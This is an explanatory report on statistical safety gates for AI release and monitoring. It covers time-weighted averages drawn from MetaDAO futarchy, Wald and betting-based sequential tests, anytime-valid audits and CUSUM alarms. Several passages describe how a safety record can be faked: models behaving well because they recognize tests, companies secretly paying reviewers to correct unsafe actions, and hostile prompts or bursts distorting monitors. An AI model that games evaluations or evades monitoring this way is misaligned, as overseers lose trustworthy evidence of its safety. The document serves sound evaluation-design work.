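Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* describes a version in which trading lasts three days and the proposal passes if the average pass price is at least 3% above the average fail price. This limits the effect of a brief surge at the end. If the two prices were equal for the first two days, the pass price would have to stay about 9% higher throughout the third. MetaDAO also limits how fast the price that enters the average can change. According to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*, it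 can move by only a set amount per minute, typically 1% to 5% of the current market price.

Delphi Digital criticizes the average for giving every hour equal weight even though most people trade toward the end. Someone could move the average by pushing the price in the quiet early hours, when few traders are there to resist. Any equally weighted average has this weakness, because a manipulator can target the readings that are easiest to move. Giving busy periods more weight, as Delphi Digital would prefer, creates a different weakness, because a manipulator can generate activity to make a period count more.

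A simpler fix is to delay the start of the average. *MetaDAO*, a third-party developer guide from May 2026, describes a typical wait of 24 hours. Spark's *Decentralizing Decision Markets on Idea Coins v1 Proposal* similarly has a 24-hour warm-up, followed by a 48-hour average. The shorter average is easier to move in principle, but more traders should be watching by the time it starts.

The end of the window needs the same care as the beginning. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024) found that MetaDAO's average kept accumulating after the deadline until someone triggered the final count, so a late price move could reverse the result. The review rated the problem low severity, and MetaDAO accepted the risk.

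MetaDAO's supporters often cite a failed attempt to rig a vote. Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, proposed buying $50,000 of META from the organization below the market price. In an interview in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?*, a MetaDAO founder said that Hawkins spent $250,000 bidding up the pass price and still lost because other traders sold to him.

The story shows that other traders can defeat a determined buyer, but it is weaker evidence that trying is expensive. When a proposal fails, trades in the pass market are reversed, so Hawkins should have recovered most of the $250,000. A manipulator in this system loses money on the false price only if the proposal passes. Similarly, a developer whose unsafe model fails a private test loses little beyond the cost of running the test, and can try again.

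The defense also needs enough traders. The developer guide warns that in smaller organizations, whose markets may hold less than $10,000 each, one large trader can move the average enough to change the result.

### An accurate average of the wrong thing

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the price in a pass market may not reflect the effects the proposal would have. If it doesn't, a longer average only measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

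One of its examples involves no price manipulation. An organization considers spending $600,000 on an advertising campaign. The campaign has a 20% chance of including a valuable promotion by a major exchange, which would make it worth $1.2 million. Otherwise it is worth $100,000. On average the campaign loses $280,000, so the organization should reject it. But pass tokens matter only if the proposal passes, which is much more likely if the promotion turns out to be included. Traders therefore price them largely for that case, in which the campaign gains $600,000, and the high price can itself get the proposal approved before anyone knows whether the promotion is included. According to the article, this calculation exaggerates the effect, because the proposal would also pass in some of the bad cases, which would lower the price.

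In another example, a company that supplies an essential service asks for a $500,000 grant in return for work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw the service if the organization refuses. The grant would lower the token's value by 1%, but the threat lowers the fail price by 3.5%. This puts the pass price above the fail price by more than the 2% margin required in this example, so the organization pays the grant even though every price reading is correct.

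A reader replied that the danger may be more theoretical than practical. If an organization approves one bad payment, traders will expect more, so they should mark down the pass price by far more than the payment. The reader recalled a request that would have cost another organization 1% or 2% of its value, and said they would have discounted its token by 5% to 10% if the request had passed. The author agreed that this could offer some protection, but doubted that one approval says much about later, separate decisions. Also, owners who expect the token to do well may keep it even if they think the proposal is harmful, in which case the price doesn't fall. The reader's argument seems reasonable for blatant overpayments, but it does little to address the advertising campaign, which nobody would see as a sign of weakness.

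To address the campaign problem, the author proposes settling bets only when chance decides whether the proposal goes ahead, and cancelling them when the organization follows the market. Traders would then have a reason to predict the proposal's actual effect. But few regulators would accept a lottery to decide whether a powerful AI system is released. The author sees no alternative to trusted reviewers who can reject threats and vague proposals. MetaDAO already has something similar. According to its transparency filing, a small group of keyholders can cancel or remove proposals, although MetaDAO plans to give up such powers eventually.

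AI evaluations have the same problem when a model recognizes its tests, and no choice between mean and median will correct it.

### What would make a false safety record expensive

On an exchange, arbitrageurs trade against a manipulated price, so the manipulator loses money again at every reading. AI evaluations have no such traders, so the cost has to come from somewhere else. If one manipulated day costs the manipulator $c$, and passing takes $k$ such days (from the earlier formula), the total cost is $k \times c$. A longer window raises $k$, but the total stays at zero if $c$ is zero.

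Suppose a company secretly pays people $5,000 a day to correct its agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. For the 3% agent, passing a one-day gate this way costs $5,000, while passing a 30-day gate costs $55,000 because it requires 11 clean days. The increase will not stop a company that expects to earn $1 million from an early release.

The company could instead fix the agent, and the gate can make that the better option. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a parallel case in which a contractor promises work that would cost $180,000. If few traders oppose the proposal, the contractor can prop up the price for only $120,000, so it does that and skips the work. If many oppose it, propping up the price would cost $300,000, so the contractor does the work. A gate on an AI system similarly encourages honesty when faking good behavior for the whole window costs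 more than achieving it. If the gate continues after release, the company has to keep paying its reviewers, and its customers get a safer agent in the meantime.

For a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test, $c$ may be close to zero, since an artificial test offers nothing real to steal or sabotage. In ordinary use, a model that wanted to misbehave would have to pass up real opportunities every day to keep behaving well. This is another reason to include ordinary use in the average, although a patient manipulator may be willing to wait.

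Developers could also try to counter manipulation by paying independent testers for each unsafe behavior they find. Like arbitrageurs, the testers would profit from exposing a false record. But an arbitrageur can look up the true price on another exchange, and the trade itself corrects the false one. A tester has to search for failures without knowing how many exist, and the developer then has to accept the findings. Testers paid for failures may also be tempted to provoke them with unrealistic prompts, so an independent judge would have to decide which failures count.

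Ethereum's change also suggests keeping the timing of measurements secret, because attackers there benefited from knowing in advance which readings they would control. If a company knows that inspectors will test its agent on the first Monday of each month, it needs to pay its hidden reviewers only on those days. If the inspectors choose days at random, the company has to pay them every day or risk getting caught. *SCWE-113*, guidance from the software security organization OWASP, recommends using long windows, capping readings, and comparing the average price with outside sources. Customer complaints and incident reports could serve as outside sources for an AI system, provided the company being judged does not control them.

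## Sequential tests for release decisions

With a 30-day window, a developer waits 30 days for a release decision even if the evidence is overwhelming after three. A sequential test checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once there is enough to decide. It needs stricter limits than an ordinary test because each additional check is another chance for random variation to look like a real result.

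### Checking until the result looks good

Suppose a company uses an ordinary test with a 5% error rate to compare a new agent with an old one that is equally safe. If it runs the test once, on a sample size chosen in advance, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If it repeats the test as data come in and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises above 5%, because each repeat is another opportunity for a false positive.

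*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall error rate when every look covers all the data so far. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for tracking deployed AI systems, gives the overall rate as $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ after $t$ looks when each look uses only a new batch of data and has an error rate of $\alpha$.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding, all data so far | Chance of a false finding, fresh batch each time |
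|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

The middle column rises more slowly because successive looks share most of their data, so their errors overlap. It still reaches 100% in the limit.

In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe a simulation at Netflix that compared two identical data streams 100 times, checking for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests with a nominal 5% error rate reported a difference in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs, while the paper's sequential test reported none.

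People who do this often mean no harm. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher, who later disavowed her team's well-known result on "power posing", recalled that checking after each group of subjects had "seemed like saving money".

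A company that plans its looks in advance can make the test at each one stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error at 5%. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which are very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the end, require little extra data. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519. But these methods require a schedule, and a company watching a live system may want to check whenever something seems odd.

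### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used for quality control in the Second World War, can compare how well two hypotheses fit the results after every observation.

For the agent in the running example, let the hypotheses be an unsafe-action rate of 1%, which is good, and 3%, which is bad. The company accepts a 5% chance of failing a 1% agent and a 5% chance of passing a 3% agent. An unsafe action is three times as likely from the bad agent as from the good one, and a safe action is 0.97/0.99 times as likely. If the actions are independent, these factors multiply, so after $n$ actions, $u$ of them unsafe, the likelihood ratio is

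$$\Lambda_n = 3^{u}\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-u}$$

The company fails the agent if the ratio rises to an upper boundary $A$, passes it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary $B$, and otherwise continues testing.

To find $A$, consider every possible record that ends in a fail. Each one is at least $A$ times as likely from a 3% agent as from a 1% agent, so a 3% agent's total chance of failing is also at least $A$ times as high. The company wants those chances to be 95% and 5%, which makes $A$ at most 0.95/0.05, or 19. The same argument for records that end in a pass makes $B$ at least 1/19. In general, if $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failing a good agent and $\beta$ the accepted chance of passing a bad one, Wald's boundaries are

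$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

These are slightly approximate, because an unsafe action usually carries the ratio past $A$ instead of exactly to it.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running total. The boundaries become plus and minus 2.94, an unsafe action adds 1.10, and a safe one subtracts 0.0204. One unsafe action therefore cancels about 54 safe ones. In practice the company could work from a short table:

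| Unsafe actions so far | Agent fails if it reaches this count by action | Agent passes if it still has this count at action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 |
| 1 | – | 200 |
| 2 | – | 254 |
| 3 | 20 | 309 |
| 4 | 75 | 364 |
| 5 | 129 | 419 |

For an agent that acts unsafely 1% of the time, the total falls by an average of 0.0092 per action. It ends near −2.94 in 95% of cases and near +2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final total is about −2.65. Dividing this by the average change per action gives an expected test length of about 290 actions, compared with about 490 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. An agent that acts unsafely 3% of the time fails after roughly 200 to 250 actions on average, about seven of them unsafe.

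If the rate stays constant, Wald's test is certain to end eventually. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it suggests that the test never became common in clinical trials because it continues forever if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. In this example, the test is slowest at a rate of about 1.8%, where good and bad evidence balance, and even then it takes about 390 actions on average by Wald's approximation. But a single run has no maximum length, so the company needs a cut-off and a rule for undecided cases.

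A bigger drawback for a safety gate is that the error bounds apply only at the two chosen rates. An agent whose rate is exactly at the 2% limit passes about 40% of the time.

### Betting against the limit

A regulator may prefer to assume that the agent's unsafe rate is at least 2% until the developer provides strong evidence against it. Testing by betting can measure that evidence. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each action before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 2%.

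Suppose the developer believes the rate is 1%. Its best bet multiplies its money by 0.99/0.98, about 1.01, after a safe action, and by 0.01/0.02, or one half, after an unsafe one. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

$$0.98\times\frac{0.99}{0.98}+0.02\times\frac{0.01}{0.02}=1$$

so the developer can expect no profit. At higher rates it loses money on average. The developer may bet only that the rate is below 2%, so it can expect to make money only if that is true. The agent passes when the developer reaches $20.

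The $20 target keeps the chance of a false pass at or below 5%. Imagine many developers whose agents are all at the limit, each of whom quits on reaching $20. Because the game is fair, they finish with an average of at most $1. If more than one in 20 had reached $20, the average would be higher than that. This is Ville's inequality. For money $W_t$ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot be expected to grow,

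$$P(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } W_t \ge 1/\alpha)\le \alpha$$

The argument doesn't depend on how often anyone checks the total, so the test is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee holds whenever the developer stops, for whatever reason.

The developer's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the claim under test is true, averages at most 1 at any stopping point. Another example is Wald's likelihood ratio, which is the money of someone who bets that the agent's rate is 3% against the claim that it is 1%. For some broader claims, no single bet works. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the bettor can then play a separate game against each version of the claim and count only the smallest sum.

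The choice of bet affects how long a safe agent takes to pass, but not the 5% guarantee. With the bet above, an agent passes after 296 actions if all of them are safe, and each unsafe action means it needs about 68 more safe ones. An agent whose actions are unsafe 1% of the time needs about 960 actions on average, compared with about 1,550 for a fixed-size test that separates 1% from 2% with 5% error rates. If the developer instead bets everything on every action being safe, an agent passes after 149 safe actions, but a single unsafe action before then loses the whole stake, and the agent can no longer pass. An agent with a 1% unsafe rate has only a 22% chance of passing this version.

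Developers can also split their money between the two strategies. With 50 cents on each, an agent that takes no unsafe actions passes after 175 actions. An early unsafe action loses the 50 cents on the bold strategy, and an agent that acts unsafely 1% of the time then needs about 1,180 actions on average to pass, instead of 960. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and it is useful when nobody knows the true rate of unsafe actions in advance.

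### Confidence sequences and their cost

The same approach can produce an estimate instead of a yes-or-no decision. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible rate and discards a rate once the bet against it reaches $20. The sets of rates that remain after each observation form a confidence sequence. The bet against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate is never discarded. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at one sample size chosen in advance.

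Checking the data repeatedly requires a wider range of uncertainty. Lindon and colleagues use a formula that estimates an entire distribution, such as how long users wait for a video to start. After 10,000 observations and at a 5% error rate, it puts the true curve within 2.8 percentage points of the measured one, compared with 1.4 points for the ordinary formula, which allows only one look. Halving the width takes about four times as much data, so someone who knows exactly how many observations they need and can resist looking early should use the ordinary formula.

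In many release decisions, the sequential test still saves data on average because clear cases end early. Its drawback is that borderline systems need more data. If the agent's true rate is 1.9%, a developer who keeps betting that it is 1% will usually lose money in the long run, and a better-chosen bet would make money only slowly.

### The floor for rare harms

Showing that a harm is rare takes a minimum number of trials, which no choice of bet can reduce. Suppose a system must have a catastrophic-failure rate below 1 in 10,000. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, showing that takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of producing such a record, so any test that passes a clean record sooner will pass that system more than 5% of the time.

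A fixed-size test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Starting with 30,000 trials and extending the test if a failure occurs brings back the repeated-looks problem. Allowing one extension raises the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is at the limit from 5% to about 8%, and allowing two raises it to about 9%.

A betting test can handle this properly. If the developer bets that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a run with no failures passes after about 33,000 trials, and each failure adds about 26,000. The test needs about 3,000 extra clean trials because it allows the developer to recover from a failure.

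These figures assume that the trials represent ordinary use. Testers can find failures much faster by concentrating on difficult cases, but they then need to know how common those cases are to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Counting trials instead of days

Sequential tests measure evidence in trials, and a busy system produces trials quickly. Under the earlier 30-day average, a manipulator had to keep a 3% agent clean for 11 days. At 10,000 actions a day, the agent can complete the 145 clean actions needed to pass Wald's test in about 21 minutes. This speed is a serious weakness if anyone can control the agent's behavior for half an hour.

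Dependence between actions causes the same problem even without a manipulator. Suppose an agent acts safely on 97 days out of 100 and unsafely all day on the other three. Its average rate of unsafe actions is 3%, but on a randomly chosen day it has a 97% chance of passing within half an hour. Wald's 5% error limit does not hold because the actions within a day are not independent, and Xie warns that this kind of dependence is normal in deployed language models.

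A simple remedy is to count only ten randomly chosen actions a day toward passing. A clean run then takes 15 days and a typical 1% agent takes about 29, so the wait is similar to the 30-day average's. The company can still count every action toward failing in a separate test, to catch a bad agent quickly.

### Staged rollouts at Netflix

Netflix runs sequential tests on new versions of its app. In a canary test, a small random group of users receives the new version while a control group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues describe two faulty releases. In one, videos took longer to start, and the test detected the problem after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. The company's earlier fixed-size tests would have needed at least 30 minutes.

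Showing that a release is harmless takes much longer. A sequential test that can only reject would run indefinitely on a good version, so Lindon and colleagues added a rule for accepting two versions as "similar enough". If a company tolerates a difference of five percentage points in the share of users who wait longer than any given time, their formula implies that the test could need up to about 58,000 observations from each group at a 1% error rate.

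The control group protects against some of the day-to-day variation that would mislead a test of one version. If a prankster floods an AI service with hostile prompts, the prompts reach both versions, and the difference between their failure rates changes less than either rate does. But both versions could be unsafe even if their failure rates are similar, so an AI developer would also need an absolute limit. A one-minute test also provides little evidence about users who arrive at other times of day.

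In a staged rollout, the developer repeats the comparison with progressively larger groups, for example 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Rare harms take longer to find in small groups. If the full service handles 10,000 actions a day, the 30,000 clean trials from the earlier example would take 300 days at the 1% stage and 30 days at the 10% stage. The developer will usually have to widen the release before it has ruled out rare failures.

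Real rollouts also track many metrics at once. With 200 metrics and a 5% error rate for each, a harmless release would trigger about ten false alarms on average. In a 2026 article, Lindon recommends e-processes partly because statisticians can correct for these false alarms even when the metrics are related in complicated ways. He also expects the problem to grow as AI agents start to run experiments themselves. An agent that checks results early, follows up on borderline findings and reports only the best ones makes the same mistakes people have made, and each false finding affects which experiments it tries next.

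### Sequential tests in AI evaluation

Most uses of sequential tests in AI evaluation so far aim to save computing time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once its estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

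The required precision was about 2.5 percentage points either way, which would be too coarse for a limit of 2%. Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare. If a model can carry out a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. When measured success falls below 1%, optstop therefore treats its uncertainty as five times larger. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

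The optstop tool uses Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior assumption about likely scores. Ramdas and colleagues explain that planned peeking does no harm if the prior reflects the evaluator's actual beliefs, but that default priors can cause problems. Because optstop uses default priors, its intervals lack a guarantee like the one from Ville's inequality.

*CELEUS* (2026) does offer that guarantee. It selects the most informative questions, predicts the scores of those it has not yet scored, and corrects for both the selection and the predictions. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored questions than earlier methods. However, the questions are only a sample of what users might ask. If half of a 5% error budget goes to this source of uncertainty, a pool of 1,000 questions widens the confidence interval by 4.7 percentage points in each direction, and further testing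 on the same pool does not remove this extra width.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to decide which questions to ask a new model, and found that random selection sometimes worked better. Wrong predictions based on the earlier results slow the test down. Rarely choosing some questions also slows it, because the evaluator must then bet cautiously in case one of them gets a surprising answer.

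Sequential tests detect clear violations especially quickly. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González et al. tested software that is supposed to limit what its output reveals about any one person. They cut the number of samples needed to detect a violation from 50,000 to a few hundred.

Sequential tests can also show how little evidence lies behind a ranking. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared ways of getting answers from a language model before a deadline. Different methods led on different tasks, but the strongest evidence for any lead was an e-value of 3.675, below the required 20. The two methods in that comparison had different results on only three of the 120 prompts. Even an e-value that started at 1 and doubled on each of those three would have reached only 8.

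### Audits that look for the weakest spot

The tests above estimate an average, but an auditor often wants to find the group of cases where a system does worst. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose each case based on earlier results. The auditor bets against the claim that the system meets a target accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases.

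Suppose the target is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in some group is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. Eight wrong answers out of 20 turn $1 into about $39, which is enough to fail the system at the 5% level.

Passing the system requires testing a different claim, because failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that there is none. Zhou and colleagues test the claim that this auditor will have found a failing group by the time it has used a set number of cases, and will keep choosing from such groups afterwards. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used that many cases, because until then an auditor about to find a failure can have exactly the same record as one that never will. An audit can therefore pass a system only after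 a minimum amount of searching, though it can fail one at any time.

The main experiment simulated a system with weak results in chemistry, using 448 graduate-level science questions. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it within 15 to 25 questions. Auditors that learned as they went needed more questions, but did much better than those that followed a fixed sampling plan. In a second experiment, on software that extracts social information from 81 clinical notes, the learning auditor concentrated on the categories with the lowest accuracy. The software agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category.

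The fixed-plan auditors often passed the flawed science system. This was mathematically correct, because the test had shown only that those auditors would not find the weakness. A regulator relying on such an audit should therefore check the auditor first, for example by seeing whether it finds a known weakness planted in a test system.

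## Alarms after release and the delay in detecting change

A release test ends with a decision, but a released system needs monitoring for as long as people use it, because it may behave well for months and then get worse at a time nobody can predict. Statisticians call the problem of detecting such a change quickest change detection. The goal is to raise an alarm soon after a real change while keeping false alarms rare.

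Lowering an alarm's threshold helps it detect a change sooner but also makes false alarms more likely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a stream of random readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after reading 500, which is too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the alarm went off 60 readings after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have gone off at reading 112, long before the change. The 60-reading delay was lucky, since the average delay for so small a change at a threshold of 2 is about 250.

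### Four rules on the same readings

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, includes 15 simulated readings that are useful for comparing alarm rules. The readings normally have a mean $\mu$ of 50 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations. For an AI deployment, each reading $x_t$ could represent a daily score for how often an agent misbehaves.

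The simplest rule looks at one reading at a time. Walter Shewhart's control charts, which became influential in factories in the 1920s and 1930s, usually raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from normal:

$$|x_t-\mu| > 3\sigma$$

Here the upper limit is 65. None of the 15 readings reaches it, and the highest, 60.7, comes before the change.

A moving average compares $m_t$, the mean of the last $W$ readings, with a tighter limit:

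$$m_t > \mu+\frac{L\sigma}{\sqrt W}$$

With $W=5$ and $L=3$, the limit is 56.7.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, has no fixed window. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced it in 1959 as the "geometric moving average". Each new value mixes the latest reading with the previous average:

$$z_t=\lambda x_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the latest reading has 20% of the weight, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. The textbook's limit for this average is about 54.9.

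The fourth rule is CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the readings are above normal, minus an allowance $k$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$C_t=\max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}+\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}-k\right)$$

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold $h$. Users usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect, in standard deviations. In the textbook's example, $h$ is 5 and $k$ is 0.5, so a reading raises the total only if it is more than half a standard deviation above normal.

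The table starts with the last reading before the change, and bold type marks each rule's first alarm.

| Reading | Value (limit 65) | Mean of last five (limit 56.7) | EWMA (limit 54.9) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 53.4 | 54.1 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 56.2 | **55.1** | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | **57.3** | 55.2 | 4.98 |
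| 12 | 57.2 | 58.3 | 55.6 | **5.91** |

All three rules that use past readings detect the change within five readings. Their order here is mostly luck, because CUSUM fell 0.02 short of its limit on reading 11.

After an alarm, CUSUM also helps estimate the size and timing of the change. The textbook uses the total to estimate the new mean as 55.2, which is close to the true mean. The last reading at which the total was zero gives a rough date for the change. In this example that was reading 1, but the change came after reading 7, so a developer looking for the software update that caused a problem should check a wide range of dates.

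### Large jumps and small lasting shifts

A fairer comparison averages over many streams. The textbook gives the average number of readings before an alarm, for a change that begins at the first reading:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading limit | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
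| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the single-reading limit, however many suspicious readings came before it, so an alarm takes 44 readings on average. CUSUM keeps a running total, which grows by about 0.5 per reading after the same shift and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 in roughly ten readings.

For a jump of four standard deviations, the single-reading limit detects the change after 1.2 readings on average and CUSUM after 2.0. When CUSUM starts at zero, one reading can set it off only if that reading is more than 5.5 standard deviations above normal. Xie, Zou and colleagues cite a proof that a single-reading rule gives the best chance of catching a change on its first reading. This rule therefore suits sudden disasters, and factories often run it alongside CUSUM.

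A moving average can be good at detecting either small or large shifts, but its window has to suit the size of the shift. After a shift of size $\delta$, the average rises by $\delta/W$ per reading, so it reaches its limit after about

$$d=\frac{L\sigma\sqrt W}{\delta}$$

readings, provided that $d$ is no longer than the window. With $L=3$, the best window for a shift of one standard deviation is about nine readings, and the delay is also about nine. A window of 36 readings doubles the delay to 18. But if the shift is only half a standard deviation, the nine-reading average rises only halfway to its limit and needs luck to cross it, while the 36-reading window is about right.

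CUSUM avoids this choice of window. Its total on any day is the evidence added up since whichever starting day gives the largest sum. Because the total never falls below zero, a long good record cannot offset the evidence of a new problem. With a moving average, old good readings hold the average down until they leave the window.

Starting the CUSUM total at half the threshold instead of at zero makes CUSUM more sensitive just after a repair or a new release, when a problem is more likely. The textbook describes this method, by Lucas and Crosier, which reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but also shortens the average time to a false alarm from 465 readings to 430.

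### The average time to a false alarm

An alarm that runs forever will eventually go off by chance, so its users need to decide how often they can accept a false alarm. The usual measure is the average number of readings before an alarm if nothing ever changes. An e-process instead guarantees a limit on the chance of ever getting a false alarm.

The average time to a false alarm can make an early one seem less likely than it is, because waiting times vary widely. For rules like CUSUM, they roughly follow an exponential distribution when false alarms are rare, so even if the average is one million interactions, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100,000.

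CUSUM can also work directly on safe and unsafe actions. iTeh's *Control charts*, a page about an international standard for CUSUM, describes using the method for counts as well as measurements. Suppose an agent's unsafe rate is normally 1% and the company wants to detect a rise to 5%. An unsafe action is five times as likely after the rise, so it adds $\ln 5$, or 1.61, to the running total. A safe action is slightly less likely after the rise, so it subtracts 0.041. CUSUM keeps the same running total as Wald's test but restarts it from zero instead of passing the agent.

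### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden showed how the delay depends on the false-alarm rate. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain his argument in *Beyond boundaries*. A company could start a new copy of Wald's test at every interaction, remove the boundary for passing, and raise the alarm as soon as any copy reaches the boundary for failing. If that boundary requires a likelihood ratio of $\gamma$, each copy has at most a $1/\gamma$ chance of ever reaching it when nothing has changed. Lorden proved that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $\gamma$ interactions.

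CUSUM does the same thing with one running total, which equals the logarithm of the strongest evidence in any of the copies. Its threshold is therefore $\ln\gamma$. After a change, each interaction adds an average amount of evidence $I$, called the information per observation, so the delay is roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

Lorden also proved that no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm can do substantially better once false alarms are very rare. He measured delay pessimistically, assuming that the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful readings. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) credits Moustakides and Ritov with the later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure at every false-alarm rate.

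If the unsafe rate rises from $p$ to $q$, the information per interaction is

$$I=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the company accepts one false alarm per million interactions, $\ln\gamma$ is 13.8. For a rise from 1% to 5%, $I$ is 0.0413 and the delay is about 335 interactions. For a rise from 1% to 2%, $I$ is 0.0039 and the delay is about 3,530 interactions. When the change is small, halving it roughly quadruples the delay.

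The time this takes depends on how busy the service is:

| Interactions per day | Delay for a rise from 1% to 5% | Delay for a rise from 1% to 2% | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 seconds | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 48 minutes | 8.5 hours | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 2.7 years |

The company takes much longer to detect a rise to 5% in the quiet service, but in all three cases the agent takes about 17 unsafe actions before the company detects the rise.

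A false alarm every day would be too many for most companies. To reduce that to one a year, the busy service has to increase $\gamma$ from 1 million to 365 million, but the delay increases only from 335 interactions to 477 interactions (41 seconds). Making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$.

These estimates are cautious. A threshold of 13.8 guarantees an average of at least one million interactions before a false alarm, but in the 5% case the actual average is about 70 million. If the company lowers the threshold until false alarms average one per million interactions, it can detect a rise to 5% in about 220 interactions and a rise to 2% in about 1,800. This is consistent with Lorden's result, which becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. At realistic rates, his formula gives the rough scale of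 the delay.

The 30-day mean in the first worked example took 7.5 days, or 75,000 actions, to detect the same rise to 5%. Most of the difference comes from its fixed limit of 2%, which is far above what luck alone could produce in 300,000 independent actions with a 1% unsafe rate. Unlike the 30-day mean, CUSUM in this form does not protect against unusual days. Nine unsafe actions in a row can trigger it, and a prankster could provoke those within minutes.

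A company can make it harder for hostile prompts to trigger CUSUM by updating it once a day and capping the evidence each day can add. With a daily cap of 5, a lasting rise to 5% triggers the alarm on the third day. A single day of hostile prompts does not trigger it, and the next normal day returns the total to zero. The delay is much longer than 48 minutes but less than half that of the 30-day mean.

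### Unsafe actions that come in bursts

The calculations so far assume that one unsafe action does not make the next more likely. This assumption often fails in practice, for example because a user who finds a trick that works will try it again.

Suppose the unsafe rate is still 1%, but unsafe actions always come in bursts of five. Each burst adds 8 to the total, so two bursts within about 55 interactions push it past the threshold of 13.8. The average time to a false alarm falls from about 70 million interactions to about 4,000, although the agent is no less safe on average. At 10,000 interactions a day, the company would get two or three false alarms daily.

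Counting each burst as one event would solve this example, but interactions rarely depend on each other in such a simple way. Xie suggests looking for a change in how the system behaves given what came before, so that a fifth attempt at the same trick counts as less surprising than the first. In theory, Lorden's formula then still holds approximately, with $I$ as the long-run average of new evidence per interaction. But this approach requires a model of how one interaction affects the next, and a bad model will bring the false alarms back.

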